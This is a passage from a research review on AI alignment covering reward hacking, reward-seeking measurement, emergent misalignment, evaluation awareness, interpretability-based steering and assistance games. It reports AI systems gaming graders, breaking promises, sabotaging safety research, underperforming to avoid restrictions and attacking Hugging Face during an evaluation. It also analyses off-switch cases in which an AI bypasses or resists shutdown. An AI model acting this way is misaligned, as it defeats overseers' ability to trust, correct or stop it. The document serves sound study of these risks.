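These results distinguish scoring well from doing the task well, but they don't show that the model represents its judge. It could have learned to praise its own answers by trial and error, without representing that something was scoring them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model by retraining it on known exploits. The repaired version was about as accurate on test data as the original. But when the researchers trained a model against it, an independent measure of quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new. Here too, it is unclear whether the trained model reasoned its way to the new exploits or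 came across them by chance, but either way the result is discouraging for developers who hope to fix a reward model one bias at a time.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims at its grader's approval should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) based the most direct test so far on this prediction, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

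Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. When GPT-5.5 saw that a grader and the users wanted different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the users wanted. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to instil beliefs about what various people and systems prefer. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, because the model could then have simply imitated that behaviour.

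They trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. If *R*₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions and *R*₂ is the same share for the second copy, the measure is

logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)).

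A positive number means the model's style follows the grader. The researchers used odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The grader and the users must have conflicting preferences, because in early trials without this conflict, models inferred one party's wishes from another's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and inferred that the leadership wanted them too. Similarly, an AI that cared only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users preferred it too.

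To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the starting model's existing lean towards the grader.

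They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models followed the grader's style more strongly as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against the users, the leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents set two of those three against each other.

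Style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
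| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's preference in both conditions, even when that meant being more honest than its developers supposedly wanted. Its odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. The pattern was similar in a task that tempted the model to falsify official reports.

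If the late checkpoint had simply been better at absorbing the documents, the gaps between users, leadership and European law would probably have widened as well. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounts for the change. However, the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and less certain. The training on documents could also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

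The test also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A schemer that wanted to survive training would also follow the grader, as the behavioural selection model predicts, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both motives as reward-seeking. But the result is hard to reconcile with a model that simply wants what its developers want. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as failures. It predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and then broke its promise.

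### Cheating that spreads

Researchers have also studied what else a model learns when reinforcement learning rewards it for cheating. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through documents in one version and through the prompt in another. They then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in unrelated tests it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

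When a sentence in the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the misconduct mostly didn't spread. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern with Llama 3.3. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail and the model had to cheat to score well, and they gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misconduct score, an average of ten measures, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across the runs without inoculation. Models trained with the inoculating prompt scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat.

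The inoculated models got the same kind of reward for the same kind of cheating as the other models, so reward alone can't explain why they turned out differently. The difference makes more sense on Turner's account, in which training strengthens the thinking that led to the action. Training a model that cheats with permission may strengthen a habit of doing what the prompt allows, while training one that cheats without permission may strengthen a willingness to break rules. This reading is plausible, but the experiment did not measure either kind of thinking.

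Giving a model a favourable view of reward hacking before it learned to cheat did not reduce its misconduct. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

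That finding is a reason for some caution about Højmark and colleagues' method, which also relies on documents to change beliefs. But the inoculation failed only after another round of reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues measured the models' behavior immediately after exposing them to the documents.

The spread of misconduct is also less regular than the original experiment suggests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the cheats, all four learned to cheat in most versions of the training, but their behaviour elsewhere varied widely. Among the models that had learned about the cheats only from documents, the one with the worst overall score framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials but misbehaved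 in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three other tests. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also drifted somewhat towards misconduct. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting gave no measurable benefit in these experiments, unlike in their own.

Neither replication directly tests whether the models aimed at the grader. A program that checks code doesn't reward framing a colleague, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to score well on its checks, such as a general readiness to break rules.

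Højmark and colleagues found a closer connection between cheating and the grader. They studied two models from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b changed its use of comprehensions by an average of 86 percentage points depending on the grader's supposed preference, as described in documents. The original version changed by 33 points. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points in the original version and 15 in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, and how a model builds lists is unrelated to tampering with tests. Training on specific cheats apparently made both models more responsive to the grader in general.

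### Reasoning about how an answer will be scored

Some models write about their graders without prompting. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's research blog that o3 did this more and more during its capabilities training. They call it *metagaming*, by analogy with a player who chooses moves using knowledge from outside the game. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included any alignment tests. Broader reasoning about grading or oversight also became more common on capability tests. The increase can't just come from longer reasoning, since metagaming rose in one test while the model's reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

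More reasoning about the grader didn't always lead to more misconduct. In one test, the model answered a survey privately and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. As training went on, the model considered a wider range of ideas about what would earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, disputes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's reading of their transcripts.

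Written reasoning can also hide the grader's influence. Golechha and colleagues found that a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour sometimes produced a model that cheated while writing as though it were solving the problem properly. A model that never mentions being tested may still have noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models on one set of prompts and found no stated awareness of a test in at least 93.9% of outputs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such statements to be extremely rare, but treats the count as a lower bound because models can notice a test without writing about it. It also found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models.

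The most serious case so far occurred outside a planned experiment, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

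The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so their behaviour is harder to explain as a collection of tricks that had worked on this scorer before. They were acting on a belief about how they would be judged, which is what Højmark and colleagues' test is meant to detect.

The agents' ultimate goal is less clear. They may have valued a passing score for its own sake, or they may have interpreted the task as getting a passing score. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so it offers little help in choosing between these explanations.

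### Evidence that models keep to the task

Other results are more reassuring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments in the period they studied, even as reasoning about reward increased. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns. The early o3 checkpoint was much less sensitive to its grader than the late one. On the Python tasks where the grader's preferences conflicted with users', the original version of Kimi K2.5 showed no difference in its use of comprehensions, but this may be because the documents described OpenAI's grader rather than Kimi's own.

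Misconduct also fell sharply in some tests between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release. In the test that tempted the model to falsify reports, the misconduct rate dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had come to value honesty or had learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the grader.

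Other tests did not show the same improvement. When the model faced a programming task it could not complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether it would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Later safety training may explain some of the improvement. In a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader tentatively suggested it as the reason the released o3 scored lower than two checkpoints from its training. The same reader quoted an earlier OpenAI post in which further capabilities training increased reasoning about reward even in models that had already had safety training. If that result holds up, developers can't assume that the effect of safety training will last.

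GPT-5.5 passed up a higher score to do what users want after recognising the choice as a test. Such behaviour would otherwise seem to be the best evidence that a model has learned the task, but here the model may only have been trying to do well on the test.

Measurements inside the network are less prone to this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite two results from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor its own writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation connected with the grader. When they pushed the model's activations away from this representation, it behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The model had evidently been using the representation to score well, but the representation might also carry information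 about the task itself, since the grader usually rewards doing the task.

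## Selecting the target inside the model

Anthropic's researchers changed Claude Fable 5's behaviour by manipulating one of its internal representations, so developers might also be able to choose what an AI aims at. If the care-home AI already represents whether the residents are well, developers could find that representation and make it the target of the AI's planning. They would not have to teach the goal through ratings, so errors in the ratings would matter much less.

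Wentworth called this "retargeting the search" in a 2022 essay, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. (*Interpretability* is the study of what goes on inside neural networks.) He assumes that the AI has an internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, and that it has developed a general-purpose search process, a part that takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. Developers would find both and set the concept as the search's goal. Suppose one planner inside the care-home AI fills the rota when its goal is "cover every shift" and cuts bills when its goal is "spend less on laundry". An engineer who knew the format of its goals could enter "the residents are well" as its goal.

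This would remove the problem of *inner alignment*, which is getting an AI to adopt the goal its training was meant to instil, but developers would still have to choose the goal. Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values". He expected that developers would have to build the target out of the AI's concepts, and repeat the process during training so that the AI didn't acquire a bad goal while its planning was still developing. He didn't think the method was robust enough for an AI far more capable than people, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

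### Making a concept attractive

In 2023 Byrnes proposed a version of this approach for the brain-like AI he has in mind. One part of such a system produces thoughts, including plans, and another part gives each thought a value that determines whether the system pursues it. He compares the proposal to a person hearing from her hero that the moon is wonderful. She starts to like moon posters, considers becoming an astronaut, and would oppose anyone who tried to blow up the moon. In his simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so raising the value of "the moon" affects every thought that includes it.

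Developers would do the same with a concept such as human flourishing. They would let the AI learn about the world, then find the internal activity associated with the phrase and give that activity a very high value. The AI could still value charging its battery, because the plan "charge the battery and so help people flourish" includes the valued concept. It would also have a reason not to fool itself into believing that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, and the plan wouldn't make anyone flourish.

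Byrnes's version needs only a system that attaches values to concepts, not a search process with a replaceable goal. But nobody has built the kind of AI it is meant for, and he said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

### Reading a direction and adding one

At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers, called activations, that define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. A linear probe estimates whether a concept is present by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results. Researchers have used such probes to look for truth.

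Unlike most probes, a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for by looking at the inputs whose activations use it.

A *steering vector* changes the activations. The simplest way to get one is to average the activations on texts that show some concept, average them on texts that don't, and subtract. While the model runs, researchers add the result at a chosen layer:

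*h* ← *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the concept.

The direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations can be a bad direction to push them along. In an invented example, one number inside the care-home AI equals a resident's comfort plus the warmth of her room, and a second number equals the warmth alone. A good probe for comfort subtracts the second from the first. If developers pushed the activations along the probe's direction, they would raise the first number and lower the second, so the AI would also behave as though the room had gone cold. If comfort and warmth vary independently, developers could avoid this by pushing along the difference between the average activations for comfortable and uncomfortable residents, which changes only the first number.

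### Which concept has been found

A direction that separates good days from bad ones might represent "the residents are well", "the inspector believes the residents are well", "the report describes the residents as being well" or a mixture. Byrnes's plan faces the same difficulty. If developers look for the activity that occurs while the AI watches a video of someone saying "human flourishing", they may find the concept of a person saying those words. He suggests studying when the candidate representation is active and what it connects to. The concept "I am being sincerely helpful" would be harder to find, because developers would need an example of the AI being sincere, and its behaviour might look the same if it weren't.

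Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separated two concepts that always went together in training. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds. All 2,066 training pictures showed land birds on land and water birds on water, so the labels matched the background as well as the bird. They then used pictures of 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds, to find the direction inside the model for "water in the background", and penalised the model according to how much its answer changed along that direction. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. In a variant that kept most of the network fixed, accuracy was about 90% when the direction came from a difference of averages and about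 80% when it came from a probe.

Developers could do something similar for the care home by writing two accounts of the same day, one in which the report mentions neglect and one in which it doesn't. The difference would help them find the concept "described as well", and they could penalise plans that depend on it. But the method only stops a model from relying on a concept that somebody has identified. The researchers knew that the background was the problem and could paste any bird onto it, but a developer can't write a matching pair of accounts for a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

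Sparse autoencoders may help with finding the unwanted concepts. In another of Fel and colleagues' experiments, every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a chest drain, and no other patient did. Without correction, the model's accuracy on its worst group of patients was 33.3%. An autoencoder with 12,288 dictionary entries analysed the X-rays. A language model then examined the 120 entries that best predicted the diagnosis and picked out those that seemed to show something other than the disease, such as drains, electrode leads and the borders of the image. Several versions of the penalty, applied to directions found this way, matched or exceeded the 56% accuracy of a model trained on balanced data, though the test had only 25 patients in each group. It also helped that people know what a chest drain looks like, and they may have no comparable description of the concepts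 that separate welfare from apparent welfare.

Training against a direction can also work when the text that activates it doesn't resemble the intended concept. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of training that made the language model OLMo 3 more *sycophantic*, meaning more willing to abandon an answer when the user objected. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic, and removing suspicious examples helped little. Penalising dependence on a sycophancy direction kept the model about as sycophantic as it was before this stage, while still letting it gain ability. But the words that activated the direction most strongly looked much like those for a random direction, and a language model's blind descriptions of them mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries. Byrnes's check of when a candidate is active would therefore have helped little here.

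In all three experiments, the researchers read a concept and reduced its influence on an answer. They removed particular wrong dependences, which is easier than specifying what the model should aim at.

### What kind of thing the target is

Even if developers found a representation of the residents' comfort, it might be unsuitable as a goal. It might be active whenever the AI reads about a comfortable resident, remembers one, or considers whether one is comfortable. A planner needs a score for each possible future, based on how many residents are comfortable, for how long, and what they give up for it. An AI that tried to make its comfort representation as active as possible could do so by thinking about comfort.

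Byrnes granted that it is odd to call a concept good, since "good" normally applies to an action or a state of the world. People do it anyway, as the moon enthusiast does. But the AI would then value a plan by how strongly it evoked the concept of flourishing, and Byrnes couldn't predict where that would lead. He thought it particularly important for the AI to treat the real world as real and videos as not real, because otherwise it might value the flourishing of characters in a film.

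*the pointer resolution problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, adds that even if a network has concepts for what people care about, they may be very fuzzy. A vague concept of comfort is enough to predict what a nurse will write. But a planner that searches for the most comfortable possible day will consider many days where the vagueness matters, such as one that every resident spends asleep.

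### Persona vectors

The most common recent use of steering is to change a model's character. A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait and use it to monitor or change the trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), scores for each trait rose steadily with *α*, and negative values suppressed the trait.

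How well this works depends on the trait, the model and the method. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering models away from unwanted traits while they ran brought the traits below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except in a Llama model steered away from making things up, where it fell to 40%. The study also trained models on data that raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the vector during that training, to reduce the model's need to learn the trait itself, preserved coherence but only partly prevented the trait. The vectors also seemed to overlap with the models' tendency to refuse requests, which mostly made the models safer. Each result comes from a single run.

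The choice of vector makes a large difference. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared methods at the same level of coherence. On one small Llama model, a constant difference-of-averages vector scored 46.1 for matching the intended traits, while another method scored 91.8. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the usual procedure couldn't extract a direction for some traits, but a vector from a related model could still work. So a failed attempt to steer a model towards a concept is weak evidence that the concept is missing from the model.

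Steering that works in one situation may not work in a new one. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering varies with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer, and can weaken when the inputs differ from those used to find the steering vector.

These studies show that steering shifts behaviour. Steering usually adds the same vector in every situation, whereas an agent with a goal acts differently in different situations to bring about the same result. If the doctor were unavailable, an AI with the goal of relieving a resident's pain would look for a pharmacist or another doctor, while an AI steered to be caring might only write about her pain more tenderly.

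### Internal features as rewards

Another approach is to use a probe's output as a reward, so that training determines how the model changes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false claims by Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each one, and other probes scored the result.

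Using the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the text that followed more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from vaguer answers.

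The probes were trained on judgements from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Computing the rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly. But the resulting reward approximates what Gemini would conclude. Gemini also judged the final results, so a mistake it makes consistently could be rewarded in training and missed in the evaluation. Using an internal feature as the reward doesn't avoid the feedback problem if the labels that define the feature come from a grader.

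*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, used probes as the only training signal to make models harmless or honest. The resulting models gave fewer harmful answers and lied less under pressure, with little loss of ability. However, they often reinterpreted harmful requests instead of refusing them. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas that it called a "bomb dish". The answer is harmless, but not what one would expect from a model that understood the danger and wanted to avoid it.

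Fel and colleagues compared that method with a reward based on the average difference between harmful and safe answers, measured on an unchanging copy of the original model. The table gives their results for a seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how many harmless requests the model still answered.

| Training | Harmfulness | Harmless requests answered |
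|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% |
| Preferences from a model that judges harm | 0.25 | 92% |
| Penalty from a regularly refitted probe | 0.16 | 98% |
| Reward from a direction in an unchanging copy | 0.01 | 80% |

Optimising a model against a probe can make the probe itself the proxy. Researchers have proposed refitting the probe as the model changes, taking the score from a frozen copy of the model, or using the score only as a reward for what the model writes. They have also proposed checking the result with newly trained probes and separate tests of behaviour. When Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy, the original harmfulness probe worked almost as well after training as before. But when they continued training for much longer, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless.

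In the most encouraging result, Fel and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen on puzzles where it had to reach a target number and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was opening the file every time within ten updates. When they subtracted an internal score for cheating from the reward, it almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without it. They then tested the models, without further training, on chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file. The original model opened the file in 30% of games, the model trained ordinarily in 99%, and the models trained with the internal score in at most 0.4%.

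This shift in behaviour carried over to a new task, and it is closer to a change of goal than anything persona vectors have achieved. But the target in the number puzzles was always the lowest number in a range that the model could see. The internal score discouraged only one way of cheating, so a model could still get full marks by noticing this pattern, which isn't quite what the puzzle was meant to test.

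### Whether a planner can take a new goal

None of these experiments identified a planner and gave it a new goal, so Wentworth's second assumption remains a matter of argument. In the discussion beneath *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader doubted that real systems would contain the right kind of search process. Searching through every plan takes far too much computation. A system might compare ten plans, or a million, and most of its intelligence would lie in how it came up with them. If it did so using shortcuts suited to its old goal, changing the goal would leave it with the wrong shortcuts.

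Wentworth replied that a system can generate shortcuts for whatever goal it has. Someone planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a guide, and this works for any two points. People also take on new goals all the time. His example was a colleague whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. A planner calls itself to solve smaller problems along the way, so Wentworth would change only the overall goal and let the planner set its own subgoals. The reader found this design plausible but still expected real systems to rely more on habits fitted to their training.

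Another reader pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with much specialised knowledge about winning. If its goal became to have as many pawns as possible, it could still search, but most of that knowledge would be useless. Similarly, a care-home planner that had spent years learning to keep costs down might plan poorly for the residents' welfare. It might lose out to systems that nobody had retargeted. A third reader thought this would matter only if competition between AI systems was intense, since a less efficient AI with the right goal could still do well enough.

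The dispute seems to depend on how much of a capable system's skill is general. Wentworth adds that if dangerous levels of intelligence require general search, a system that can't be retargeted may not be very dangerous. But a system made of specialised habits could still do a lot of harm in a care home.

### Keeping the target as the model learns

A direction that means "the residents are well" today may mean something else after more training. In one of Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, the direction of the difference between harmful and safe answers turned by about 50 degrees during training, although the original probe could still tell the two apart. In the bird experiments, the researchers could recalculate the direction every 100 steps because the same labelled pictures remained valid throughout. Developers who wanted to find "the residents are well" again in a more capable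 AI would need examples they could still label correctly.

In Byrnes's plan, developers have to wait until the AI understands flourishing but act before it is willing and able to undermine them. Afterwards, the AI will also come to place some value on anything that helps people flourish, such as keeping lists or earning money, for its own sake. Byrnes hoped that flourishing would remain by far the most attractive concept to the AI, but acknowledged that it might reflect on its values and decide otherwise.

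The concept may also become ambiguous as the world changes. Once a sedative can keep ill residents contented, the AI will have to decide whether "the residents are well" means they are contented or healthy, and nothing in Byrnes's plan controls how it decides.

Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* at the end of 2025 that plans of this type have "severe issues", which might not be solvable. His main concern was that they fit badly with an AI that keeps learning and has to extend its concepts to new kinds of situations.

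## Having the AI infer the target from people

Byrnes's plan fixes a concept in advance and relies on the AI to extend it well. Developers could instead give the AI the goal "whatever these residents value" and have it work out what that is from what people say and do. A rating would then be evidence about the goal, as a thermometer reading is evidence about a fever. Dewey's 2011 value learners were agents of this kind.

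### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. It consists of

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
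- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state *s*, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants;
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

Only the human observes θ. At every step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Because the robot's payoff is the human's own reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though no rule requires either.

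In a hypothetical care-home case, the AI can let a resident walk in the garden alone or send a carer with her. It assigns a 70% probability to her wanting solitude and a 30% probability to her being afraid of falling. Asking her reduces utility by 1 because it interrupts her morning.

| What the AI does | She wants solitude | She is afraid of falling | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her walk alone | 10 | −10 | 4 |
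| Sends a carer | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Asks, then does what suits her | 9 | 5 | 7.8 |

Nobody told the AI to ask questions. It asks because the answer could change what it does.

People also have a reason to act differently when a robot is learning from them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items of stationery while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she did the same here, a robot that expected her to act as she would alone would infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot understands that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

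### Ratings as evidence

An AI that aims at ratings gains by entering a good one itself, but an AI in an assistance game gains nothing by doing so, because the forged rating changes neither the residents' condition nor what they value. The AI knows the rating is forged, so it learns nothing from it and misses what it would have learned from a genuine one. It also has some reason to keep the inspector well informed, since that makes her ratings better evidence.

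All this depends on the AI's model of how ratings come about. If the AI assumes every rating on file is the inspector's sincere judgement, a forged rating raises its estimate of how well things are going, so it again has a motive to forge ratings. Answers that nobody has forged can mislead it too. Suppose residents who are afraid of falling always say they would like to walk alone, because they don't want to be a burden. An AI that believes them gets an expected reward of 3 in the garden case. An AI that knew they were being polite would send a carer without asking and get 4.6.

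Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people's behaviour alone can't supply this model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the robot should conclude from one action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. For example, the robot learns little from hearing "I'm fine" from a resident who says it every day.

### An assistant that builds houses

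For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house that only the player has seen in advance. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct action with a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

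An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Most blocks placed without knowing the goal are wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses separate parts of its network to predict the goal and the player's next action, and a search uses both predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated player, this assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158.

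The quality of the assistant also depended on how the player was simulated. Player models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real people badly. The best assistants came from player models that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play. Real players rated such an assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks.

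This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful scale, but it doesn't address the pointers problem. Training used the true reward, because a goal house is a grid of blocks that a computer can compare with the finished building. Nobody can score comfort that way. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play the user and another judge whether the conversation achieved the user's task. They expect less deception, since the judge is given the task and the assistant would get no reward for fooling the user. But the judge would still be a grader, and the assistant could learn to produce whatever it mistakenly rewards.

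People's wishes also change from one task to the next. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games in which the human's private information may drift.

### When the players see different things

In the original game both players see the whole state, but the care-home AI sees things the manager doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies how such a difference in what they see affects an AI's willingness to let people switch it off. In the earlier *off-switch game*, an AI may act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the human is rational and knows everything relevant, an AI that is unsure whether its action would help does best by waiting.

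This can fail when the players have different information, even if both want the same thing. In one example, the AI has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is the old or the modern kind. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
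| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code to run only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The human and the AI do better, with an average payoff of 1.75, if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So the best joint policy has the AI bypass the off switch half the time. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a human who has all the information it has. If the human has less than that, giving them more information can make the AI defer less.

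Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an AI which shares the human's goal perfectly may still have reasons to hide things from her. One reason is to send a message. If the care-home AI could not speak, it might remove a supplier's page from the manager's folder, and a manager who knew its habits would understand that the supplier was unreliable. It might also hide the prices of two meals to find out which one a resident prefers. A third reason is that some people make more mistakes when they have more to consider.

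Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the AI's policy still forms accurate probabilities. A manager who didn't know the policy would just be missing a page. The second reason no longer applies if people can tell the AI their preferences directly.

### Fully updated deference

An AI that is unsure of its goal may be easy to correct at first, because an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it has misunderstood. Suppose the manager tries to switch it off, and the AI concludes that the residents are equally likely to value comfort or independence. A compromise would score 5 out of 10 either way. The staff know which one the residents value and would score 7 without the AI, so the AI prefers to be off. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why this deference may not last.

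But the AI could also refuse to shut down, study the residents until it knew which of the two they valued, and then score 9. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown immediately. Resisting is fine if the residents do value one of the two. But if they mainly value company, which neither hypothesis mentions, the AI will resist just as firmly and pursue the wrong thing.

Developers might try to build an AI that believes it can't learn any more by watching people. Arbital argues that this removes the AI's reason to defer to them. The AI defers because people act on knowledge of the right goal, and if they do, it can learn about that goal by watching them.

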